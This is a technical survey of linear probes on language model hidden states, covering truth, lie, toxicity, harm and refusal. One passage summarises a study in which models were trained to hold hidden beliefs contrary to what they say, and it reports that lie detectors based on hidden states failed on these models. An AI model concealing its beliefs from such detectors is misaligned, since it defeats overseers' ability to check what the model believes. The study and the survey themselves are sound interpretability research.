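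Suppose a probe recovers the model's own verdict perfectly, and the verdict is wrong for a random share $\varepsilon$ of both true and false statements. The probe's AUROC against the truth is then $1 - \varepsilon$, or 0.9 if the model is wrong about one statement in ten. These random errors also multiply the covariance between the hidden state and the label by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which leaves the direction of a least-squares probe unchanged. Systematic errors are worse because they can change the direction. If the model's verdict is "true" for a set of popular misconceptions, training on truth labels favors a probe that uses any feature identifying them, even if the verdict doesn't depend on that feature.

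Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third label, "neither", for statements the model could not have learned. They wrote these statements using invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and combined them with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Across 16 models, probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false, even with a calibration step that allowed them to abstain. A probe with three classes did much better.

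The third class doesn't solve the original problem, because the labels for real statements still come from databases and dictionaries. A model may know no more about an obscure medicine than about an invented one. The probe for "neither" could also be detecting unusual names rather than the model's lack of knowledge.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and conclude that truth and falsehood don't lie on a single axis. Including invented statements as a third class could produce this result by itself. Suppose the average hidden states are $(1, 0)$ for true statements, $(-1, 0)$ for false ones and $(0, 3)$ for invented ones, with the second coordinate measuring how unfamiliar the names are. The difference-of-means direction for "true" against the rest is $(1.5, -1.5)$, and for "false" against the rest it is $(-1.5, -1.5)$. These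 directions are at right angles, even though true and false statements differ only along the first coordinate. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used support vector machines, which find directions differently but also had to separate both classes from the invented statements.

The right label depends on the probe's purpose. Labels for whether a statement is true suit a probe for factual errors, but a probe for lies needs labels for whether the model represents the statement as true. Bao and colleagues point out that a falsehood is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Labels of this second kind are harder to obtain. Ying and colleagues used the answer the model gave before it saw the user's opinion. But a model that changes its answer after an expert disagrees may have been persuaded, in which case it is wrong to label the new answer a lie.

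Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, instead trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. He verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to new tasks. When ordinary models were prompted to lie, all four detectors he tested worked better on more capable models. The two detectors that used hidden states and the one that used output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only the detector that used the written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the comparison favours it because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

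## What do probes trained on toxicity scores and harm labels measure?

A toxicity score is a judgement by people, or by a classifier trained on their judgements, and a probe trained on such scores learns to predict that judgement. There is no external reference for toxicity like the map anyone can use to check whether Bissau is in Congo. The probe's direction may therefore reflect a concept the model has formed, the scorer's tendencies, or both.

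### Where toxicity scores come from

Many studies start from human ratings of online comments, such as those in the Jigsaw and Civil Comments datasets. Raters disagree, so converting their ratings to labels with a cut-off introduces noise. Suppose ten people rate each comment, its score is the share who call it toxic, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. A comment that 40% of the population would call toxic then has a 37% chance of being labelled toxic, depending on who rates it. The chance is only 0.2% for a comment that 10% would call toxic, so most of the noise falls on borderline cases.

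A different pool of raters would also produce a somewhat different target for the same texts. Google's Perspective API team, whose service scores text for toxicity, reports that raters' identity has a statistically significant effect on how they annotate identity-related comments.

A classifier's score is an easier target to obtain. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had the small language model Gemma-3-1B reply to toxic comments from Civil Comments. A RoBERTa-based classifier gave each reply a score between 0 and 1, and they labelled replies that scored at least 0.5 as toxic. The cut-off alone can change a probe's direction, as it did for word counts on the unit square, and the labels also include the classifier's errors.

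How these errors affect the probe follows from the ridge formula, in which the weights are linear in the target. If the score is $y = t + e$, where $t$ is the toxicity that the researcher has in mind and $e$ is the scorer's error, then for a fixed $\lambda$

$$w_y = w_t + w_e .$$

Here $w_e$ is the weight vector of a probe whose target is the error itself. Errors unrelated to the hidden state add only sampling noise, but errors that the hidden state predicts become part of the toxicity direction.

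*Toxic Bias* found that Perspective API gives German text significantly higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. If a scorer adds 0.1 to every German comment in a multilingual sample, the probe's weights equal the weights of a toxicity probe plus 0.1 times the weights of a probe for whether the text is German. If the sample has only one language, the error is constant and doesn't affect the weights.

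Offensive words cause a similar problem. The documentation of a moderation plugin for the forum software Discourse mentions a friendly declaration of love that contains a swear word. Perspective's standard model flags this sentence at the default threshold, but its severe-toxicity model doesn't.

Some targets depend on single words by design. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) removes or masks one token at a time in a generated text, scores the text again, and labels the token as toxic if the score drops far enough. If a text contains two insults and either one is enough to keep the score high, removing just one barely lowers the score, so neither gets the label.

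The scorer may also change over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues warn in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that Perspective API's providers often retrain it, which can invalidate comparisons with older scores. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 61 papers that used the service to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. The service closes at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, researchers can reuse stored scores as probe targets but cannot score new text with it.

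### Text that a model reads and text that it writes

A toxicity label can describe either a model's input or its output. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) probed GPT-2 for the toxicity of its input, averaging the last layer's hidden states over all tokens. The paper describes the resulting direction as an aggregate of the signals that help classify an input as toxic. Such a probe could score well on a model that never writes anything abusive. For example, a model given a harassment report that quotes an insult may well detect the insult and continue the report politely.

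Wehner and Fritz wanted to study the model's own writing, so they averaged the hidden states over only the tokens of each reply. All their prompts were toxic, so a probe could not succeed merely by telling toxic prompts from harmless ones. But once the model has written an insult, that insult is part of the input for every later token. The averaged state may therefore show that the reply already contains an insult rather than that the model was going to write one.

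A probe that predicts what the model will generate has to read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before generation starts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses this position partly to keep generated tokens from contaminating the hidden state. But if the model samples its replies at random, two replies to the same prompt can have different labels even though the hidden state is the same, so the probe can at best predict how often the prompt leads to a toxic reply.

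Even at this position, the two labels are hard to separate if toxic prompts tend to draw toxic replies. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) examined more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models and found that the hidden states strongly encode the toxicity of both the input and the output, particularly in the lower layers. A probe trained to predict the output's toxicity could therefore be relying partly on the input's. Testing it on equally toxic prompts whose replies differ in toxicity would show how much.

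### A model with toxic training data and one without

If the texts, labels and probe stay the same while the model changes, the scorer cannot explain a difference in the results. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with Olmo-1B, a language model with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. The researchers trained versions of it on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data.

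For the probes, they used 8,960 texts from the ToxiGen dataset that humans had labeled as toxic or not. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, trained a separate linear classifier for each of the 384 heads on four fifths of the texts, and measured its accuracy on the rest. Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model with 25% forum posts than in the one with none. The model with forum posts also had more heads with unusually high accuracy.

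The average gain is small, so probes are nearly as accurate on a model that has seen almost no toxic text, perhaps because they can use ordinary features such as the topic or the groups a text mentions. The model trained with forum posts also had more training data in total, 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion, which could account for some of the gain.

Li and colleagues also trained probes on the residual stream with Jigsaw labels, then found the 50 tokens whose unembedding vectors were closest to the probe direction at the most accurate layer. About 11 of these tokens were toxic words in the model trained with forum posts, compared with about 6 in the other model. The same labels therefore produced a direction closer to toxic words in the first model.

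Evidence from steering suggests that the difference matters for behaviour. Without steering, models trained on more forum posts wrote more toxic text. When Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of 30 heads away from toxicity, the steered models became less toxic as the share of forum posts in their training data rose, then more toxic again at larger shares.

### Toxicity and truthfulness in the same models

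Comparing two probe targets in the same model holds the network fixed. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained difference-of-means probes for toxicity, truthfulness, sentiment and reasoning on the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The toxicity examples came from ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences paired with polite rewrites. The truthfulness examples were true and false statements about cities, translations and other facts.

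Palit and colleagues then replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which reconstructs the blocks' outputs from a small number of active features. They used it to trace which features raise each probe's score $\theta^\top h$, where $\theta$ is the probe direction. Earlier work with this method mostly traced which features raise the logit of a particular next token.

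For each probe, they chose the layer where the average score of the positive examples rises most steeply, which they call the belief point. At that layer, they removed the features that contributed to the probe's score but not to the next-token logit.

| Model and target | Layer | Probe accuracy | Score before removal | Score after removal | Next tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 22 | 90.0% | 102.52 | 41.28 | 0% |
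| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 14 | 88.2% | 41.87 | 29.84 | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 14 | 90.9% | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 1 | 55.2% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% |

Palit and colleagues report that toxicity is linearly decodable from early layers in both models, so the layers in the table do not show where it first becomes readable. The steepest rise depends on the scale of the hidden states and can occur late just because their magnitude grows. In Llama, the truthfulness probe was right only 55.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the contrast between the two targets depends on the Gemma results.

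In Gemma, the toxicity score depends mostly on the words in the prompt. Palit and colleagues predicted the probe's margin on each prompt using only the presence or absence of 100 features. The rank correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.66 at every layer and reached 0.86. Two features from the first layer dominate the score. One responds to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. Each is present in about half of the prompts, and the predicted margin shifts by more than 17 points when either is present.

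They chose ParaDetox because the two sentences in each pair share a topic, and they argue that a probe trained on such pairs has to isolate an intent to harm. But a polite rewrite keeps the meaning and replaces the offensive wording, so the two classes differ mainly in wording. A probe that detects offensive words would do well on this target even if the model also represented hostile intent. Testing for that representation would require hostile sentences without swear words and friendly sentences with them.

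For truthfulness, Palit and colleagues found no comparable switch in the first layer. Predictions of the probe's margin were best at layer 12, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Several of the informative features came from layer 9, and each was active in only 14 to 21 of 100 prompts but shifted the margin sharply. One responds to place names, and Palit and colleagues connect it to false statements that put a city in the wrong country. It may therefore reflect the choice of statements as much as their truth.

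*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found that a toxicity probe at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B spread its weights over many coordinates. This is compatible with the finding that a score can depend on few transcoder features, because each feature is a direction that can involve every coordinate.

Palit and colleagues conclude from the removals that models represent a concept and generate the next token through separate mechanisms. For toxicity in Gemma, removing the features specific to the next token always changed that token but barely changed the probe's score. Some of this separation follows from how the features were selected, since features outside the logit's graph had little influence on the logit to begin with. The rest of the reply could also change even when the next token doesn't. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the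 features shared by both graphs cut the score by 93% and changed 67% of next tokens.

### Are the directions naturally orthogonal?

Palit and colleagues also report that the four concept directions are nearly at right angles, with a largest absolute cosine of 0.069. They regard this as a property of the model's geometry, but they measured the cosines after applying Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes any set of linearly independent vectors orthogonal by subtracting from each vector its projections onto the earlier ones. For example, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ have a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting the second vector's projection onto the first turns the second into $(0, 0.6)$, and the cosine becomes 0.

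A cosine near zero after this step is therefore no evidence about the original directions, and Palit and colleagues don't report the cosines from before it. They describe two features that lower the toxicity score and raise the truthfulness score, which they interpret as markers of neutral, factual language. These features suggest that the original directions are partly opposed. Palit and colleagues used the original directions to trace features, so the problem doesn't affect those results.

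### Harmful requests and refused requests

Safety researchers often label requests to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. Chatbots are trained to refuse harmful requests, so this label usually matches whether the model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1.

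The two directions differ because Zhao and colleagues took them from different token positions. The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the request, and the refusal direction comes from the last token of the fixed text that the chat format adds after it. The labels can't have produced this difference, because they calculated both directions mainly from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. The harm and refusal labels split these examples identically, so at any one token position they give the same difference of means.

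To find out which label each position follows, Zhao and colleagues needed requests on which the labels disagree, namely harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. This is similar to testing a truth probe on negated statements after training it on affirmative ones. An accepted harmful request lies on the harmful side of the midpoint between the two groups' average states if harmfulness shifts the hidden state at that position more than refusal does, and on the other side if refusal shifts it more. Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison using cosine similarity to each group's average state. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests were on average closer to the harmful group, and refused harmless ones were closer to the harmless group. At the end of the added text, the pattern was reversed, though in Llama 2 only in later layers.

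Some of the refused harmless requests used violent words in an innocent sense, such as a question about how to "strangle" options, a financial strategy. The hidden states at the end of these requests still fell on the harmless side, so they reflect more than the presence of alarming words.

However, the groups overlap a good deal despite their different averages. Using the position at the end of the request, Zhao and colleagues correctly classified 93.9% of individual accepted harmful requests in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2.

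Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse nearly all of them (up to 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction). The two directions had different effects when Zhao and colleagues asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

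A cleaner comparison would vary either harmfulness or refusal while holding the other fixed, at a single token position. Zhao and colleagues mention that Siu and others did this by comparing harmful and harmless requests that were all refused, at the end of the added text. The resulting direction did not always elicit refusals effectively, which is consistent with it capturing harmfulness without refusal.

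The harm label also combines different kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. A dataset with more questions about fraud and fewer about violence would probably give a different general harmfulness direction.

### Two scorers and one set of hidden states

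A toxicity direction reflects both the model and the scorer, because the probe's weights depend on the covariance between the model's hidden states and the scorer's judgements. In the experiments with Olmo-1B, the probes changed while the labels stayed the same, which shows the model's influence. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* reports that the direction also rotates substantially from layer to layer within a model, so no shared direction is adequate for the whole network.

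Researchers can construct a toxicity direction without toxicity labels, but they usually still use a toxicity scorer to evaluate it. Pettyjohn and colleagues derived their direction from the unembedding and used a classifier, Toxic-BERT, to judge whether subtracting it made the model's text less toxic. By this measure, subtracting it worked best at the inputs to the attention blocks in GPT-2, but had almost no effect there in Llama-3-8B.

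To measure how much a probe depends on the scorer, one would have two scorers, $A$ and $B$, rate the same texts, put their scores on a common scale, and train a ridge probe on each set of scores using the same hidden states and the same $\lambda$. Li and colleagues used two sets of human labels, but on different activations, which rules out this comparison. Since the weights are linear in the target, the difference between the two probes is a probe for the scorers' disagreement, $y_A - y_B$. If that probe has an $R^2$ near zero on held-out texts, there is no sign that the disagreement is linearly decodable, and the two toxicity probes should differ by little more than sampling noise. A high $R^2$ means that each probe has learned something specific to its scorer.

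For instance, suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates with equal variance, $t$ for hostility and $s$ for swearing. If scorer $A$ gives $t + s$ and scorer $B$ gives $t + 0.2s$, probes trained on each score both have an $R^2$ of 1, and their directions have a cosine of 0.83. A probe trained on the difference between the scores, $0.8s$, also has an $R^2$ of 1, and its direction lies along $s$, which shows that the scorers disagree because they weight swearing differently.

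A low cosine similarity between the two toxicity probes would indicate an effect of the scorer only if it were clearly below the similarity between probes that share a scorer. When Wehner and Fritz trained several probes at one layer with the same classifier, each on a different sample of 500 replies, the directions already had low cosine similarity.

Testing the probes on texts where the scorers disagree would show which scorer's judgements each probe matches. Subtracting each probe's direction from the hidden states would then test whether the model uses that direction when writing. Both scorers should rate the resulting text, because a direction trained on one scorer's judgements could look more effective when the same scorer rates the result.

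## How can findings from different targets be compared fairly?

Suppose one probe predicts its target with an $R^2$ of 0.9, and another probe on the same hidden states predicts a different target with an $R^2$ of 0.7. This doesn't show that the network represents the first target better. A count of the words in the input might predict the first target with an $R^2$ of 0.85 and the second with only 0.1. The second target might also be partly random, so nothing computed from the input could exceed 0.8. The first probe would then have improved on the word count by 0.05 of a possible 0.15, or 33%, and the second by 0.6 of a possible 0.7, or 86%.

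The score for guessing differs between targets. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a baseline that predicted labels only from their position in the sequence was right 50% of the time on one task, 24% on another and 18% on a third.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a probe's accuracy on a real target with its accuracy on a random one. The real target was each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags, and the hidden states came from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's *selectivity*.

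| Hidden states and probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1, nonlinear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network, linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one on parts of speech, but it was much better at memorising. The second layer is more selective than the first, but slightly less accurate on parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is more accurate because a probe can recognise individual words more easily there. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer is barely better than an untrained network.

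One problem with selectivity is that it depends on the probe's settings. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, for example, raised selectivity on layer 1 from 26.0 to 33.0. Another problem is that accuracy on the control task's random tags, which was meant to measure only the probe's capacity, also depends on the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy drops substantially when the probes are applied to a randomly initialised model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table solves the control task, whereas a real tagger has to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb in each sentence. Two targets can therefore differ in selectivity because their control tasks differ in difficulty.

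A control is more informative if it preserves the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to separate successful from failed states, but the success rate varied with token position, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B.

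Random labels are a weaker test of a difference-of-means direction computed from separate examples, because nothing is fitted to the test set. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) therefore adds a control with random directions and measures results in units of each control's spread. The two controls differed more in their spread than in their averages. An AUROC 0.05 above a control's average is strong evidence if the control's spread is 0.01, but not if it is 0.05.

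### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A control task measures how much a probe can memorise, but not how much the input gives away. For that, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between two reference points. Let $T$ be the target, $I$ the full input, and $O$ a simple description of the input that the researcher chooses. The *floor* is the highest $R^2$ that any predictor can reach from $O$, and the *ceiling* is the highest that any predictor can reach from $I$:

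$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} .$$

The difference between them is the *headroom*. A probe with score $R_H^2$ recovers the share

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

of it. The share can be negative, because a probe may do worse than the simple description.

Garg applied this to the two codings of the Othello board, using accuracy in place of $R^2$. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. The simple description records whether a player has placed a disc on a square, which player it was, and how many moves ago. This is the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. It predicts black, white or empty with an accuracy of about 0.80, while the linear probe for this target reached about 0.74:

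$$U_H = \frac{0.74 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = -0.30 .$$

So the probe did worse than a record of who played where. A nonlinear probe reached 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom. For the target "mine", "yours" or "empty", the floor is 0.81, and a linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.986 and recovered 92% of the headroom. This is good evidence that the network tracks which discs have changed colour, because that is the only information missing from the record of who played where.

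The floor of 0.80 came from a nonlinear predictor, whereas the probe is linear. A linear predictor given the same description reached 0.76, still above the probe. The choice of description affects the floor more. If the description contains only the move number and the square's position, the floor is 0.62, and the linear black-and-white probe recovers 33% of the headroom instead of −30%. Garg therefore recommends reporting results for a series of increasingly rich descriptions when no single one is the obvious choice.

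Garg also computed floors for probes that Gurnee and Tegmark had trained on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and headlines. Here the simple description consists of counts of short letter sequences in the name or headline.

| Target | Floor ($R^2$) | Probe, 7B | Share of headroom, 7B | Probe, 70B | Share of headroom, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 70% | 0.91 | 77% |
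| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 63% | 0.86 | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | −17% | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 46% | 0.83 | 58% |
| Entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79 | 75% | 0.89 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 21% | 0.75 | 54% |

In the 7B model, the probes for historical figures and entertainment works both have an $R^2$ of 0.79, but the first recovers 46% of the headroom and the second 75%. In the 70B model, the probe for places worldwide has a higher $R^2$ than the probe for entertainment works but recovers a smaller share of the headroom. The scores for New York City are not evidence of a map of the city, because borough names and numbers in the strings predict location about as well as the probes do.

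The problem is worst for probes of user attributes. Chen and others trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a conversation, and the probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used only the wording reached 0.92 to 0.98, because the conversations were written by language models playing users with those attributes. These probes have some of the highest scores in Garg's comparison but almost no headroom.

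All these shares are approximate. A place name determines the place, so the true floor for a letter-based description is much higher than Garg's estimate, which measures only what a predictor can learn from the probe's training examples. Better predictors would raise the estimated floor and reduce the shares. Garg also couldn't estimate the ceilings for Llama-2 and set them to 1, which makes positive shares too low if the true ceilings are below 1. A gap of a few points between two targets is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

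The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Each study's weight should depend on its sampling variance, which is part of the input, and on how much the true effects vary between studies, which the model has to infer. The probe target was the logarithm of the total weight. On data with relatively more sampling noise, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about the target, not because the hidden states had got worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's share of the headroom went from 78% to 82%.

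The hidden state can add information to the simple description even when the share is negative. Suppose $T = O + Z$, where $O$ and $Z$ are independent with variances 0.8 and 0.2, and the hidden state contains only $Z$. The floor is 0.8, the ceiling is 1 and the probe's $R^2$ is 0.2, so $U_H$ is −3, even though the hidden state supplies everything that $O$ lacks. *Conditional probing*, which Hewitt and others proposed in 2021, would detect this. It trains a probe on $O$ and the hidden state together and measures the gain over $O$ alone, which here is 0.2, the entire headroom. In Othello, disc placement accounts for the accuracy of the black-and-white probe, but only a combined probe could show whether the hidden state adds anything to disc placement.

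### How much of the hidden state does the target explain?

A probe can recover all of a target from a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also predict in the opposite direction. They fit a linear map from the target $y$ to the hidden state and measure how much of the hidden state's variance it explains:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{E\lVert h - W_{\text{rev}}\,y - \mu \rVert^2}{E\lVert h - E[h] \rVert^2} .$$

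For a single numerical target, the forward and reverse scores both follow from $c$, the covariance between the hidden state and the target:

$$R^2 = \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}, \qquad R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{c^\top c}{\mathrm{Var}(y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma} .$$

The forward score divides by the variance in each direction, so a low-variance direction can count as much as a high-variance one. The reverse score divides by the total variance. In the six-state example, the logit margin has a forward score of 1 and a reverse score of 0.63, while the toxicity rating has a forward score of 0.75 and a reverse score of 0.47.

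The reverse score also has a ceiling. A target with $r$ independent components can explain no more of the variance in the hidden states than their $r$ leading principal components do. In the six-state example, the ceiling is 0.75 for any one-component target. Two one-component targets on the same hidden states have the same ceiling, so their reverse scores are easier to compare than their forward scores.

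Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation in which even a wide random network passed the linear probe. The reverse $R^2$ was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a network trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 0.99 for one trained with it. Weight decay matters because reading a variable from a low-variance direction requires large output weights, and penalising them encourages the network to put the variables where its hidden states vary most.

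Pretrained image models fall between these extremes. Kutluozen and colleagues drew cartoon scenes with known positions for people and animals and probed DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. The forward $R^2$ for the positions was 0.88. The same architecture with random weights scored 0.33, or 0.66 with a tuned ridge penalty. The reverse scores were 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the random one. In one of the two drawing styles, the pretrained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the random one 5%. On photographs of faces, with 40 labelled attributes as the target, pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and random ones 7% to 11%.

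The two scores can also move in opposite directions. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested on the cartoon scenes, the forward $R^2$ rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The positions were easier to decode from the larger models but explained a smaller share of the variance in their hidden states. A general-purpose model has to represent much more than the positions of a few objects, so this smaller share is not a defect.

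On two standard benchmarks of computer-generated or controlled images, the pretrained models had higher forward scores but lower reverse scores than their random counterparts. The random models' hidden states varied in only a few directions on these images, so a target could easily explain much of their variance. For two of the six combinations of model and benchmark, which model had the higher reverse score depended on how the researchers had coded the target.

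The reverse score can also be low when the hidden state depends only on the target but does so nonlinearly. Let $x$ be uniform between −1 and 1 and let the hidden state be $h = (x, 3x^2)$. A linear probe recovers $x$ perfectly from $h$. However, $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, so a linear map from $x$ explains only the first coordinate, and the reverse $R^2$ is 0.29. A nonlinear map from $x$ would explain the whole state.

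### Comparing directions

Researchers often compute the cosine between two targets' probe directions to find out whether the targets share a representation, but the cosine depends on the coordinates of the hidden states. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how directions change when an invertible matrix $A$ replaces each hidden state $h$ by $Ah$. A probe's weights $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give every input the same score as before, while a difference $v$ between hidden states, such as a difference of means, becomes $Av$. Both changes can alter the cosine between two directions unless $A$ is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform scaling.

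The correlation between two probes' scores does not depend on the coordinates, because the scores themselves don't change. In the formula for the correlation, the new covariance matrix $A\Sigma A^\top$ cancels the change in the weights:

$$(A^{-\top}w_1)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)(A^{-\top}w_2) = w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2 .$$

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and each coordinate is a probe target. The least-squares directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with a cosine of 0, although the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.8. The covariance directions, which correspond to differences of means for binary labels, are $(1, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 1)$, with a cosine of 0.98. From the same data, one researcher could call these representations independent and another could call them nearly identical.

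The score correlation has a different weakness in that it depends on the inputs. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that if French texts are disproportionately about men, a probe for language can learn to use gender. Its scores would then correlate with those of a gender probe because of the sample. It is therefore useful to compare the score correlation with the correlation between the two targets in the same data, and better to measure it again on a second sample in which the targets are independent.

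In some parts of a transformer, cosines can change even though the model still computes the same function. An attention head compares tokens by multiplying a query vector with a key vector. Yao and colleagues note that multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every such product unchanged. In standard attention, the model's output therefore stays the same, but the cosines between keys can change. The KeyDiff method uses these cosines to choose which keys to delete from memory, so it could delete different tokens in two models that otherwise behave identically. This particular change of coordinates does not affect the residual stream.

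Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network's hidden states are facts about that network and its particular weights. But they argue that anyone who wants to attribute the angles to more than one training run must show that they are stable across runs.

Park and colleagues propose replacing the usual Euclidean inner product. Training does not determine which inner product to use, since models with identical outputs can have different hidden coordinates. Their *causal inner product* makes two concepts orthogonal if they can be varied independently. Language and gender can be, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They estimate this inner product from the unembedding matrix, and under it the direction that measures a concept is also the direction that changes it.

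This makes angles meaningful relative to a stated principle, but the orthogonality of independent concepts is then partly an assumption. Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Golechha and others that rescaling the states to equal variance can itself produce near-orthogonality.

### What several probes read together

Lee and Kondor use a *quotient space* to describe what a whole set of targets covers, which comparing directions in pairs does not show. Let $w_1, \dots, w_k$ be the weight vectors of $k$ probes, and let $K$ be the space of all directions $v$ for which $w_j^\top v = 0$ for every probe. In the quotient $H/K$, two hidden states count as the same if they differ only by a vector in $K$, which means that every probe gives them the same score.

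One can calculate it by stacking the weight vectors into a matrix $W$ and taking its singular value decomposition. The singular vectors with nonzero singular values give coordinates for the quotient, and their number is the rank of $W$. Eleven probes therefore depend on at most 11 dimensions of a state that has thousands. If two probes are nearly parallel, as can happen with toxicity scores from two similar classifiers, the second adds little to the space and makes the calculation numerically unstable.

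Lee and Kondor proved that if two sets of probes on different models give the same scores, and no probe is redundant, an invertible linear map exactly relates their quotients. The rest of the hidden states need not match. They used this result to transfer probes without labels from the target model. They trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B, ran unlabelled texts through that model and the target model, and fitted a linear map between the quotients.

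| Target (AUROC) | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Mistral-7B, transferred | Random weights, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

A probe's score in the original model is a poor guide to how well its target transfers to another model. The probes for toxicity and jailbreaking were equally accurate in Qwen, but the jailbreaking probe lost most of its advantage over chance in Mistral. The probe for harmful content had the lowest score in Qwen, but its score barely fell in Mistral.

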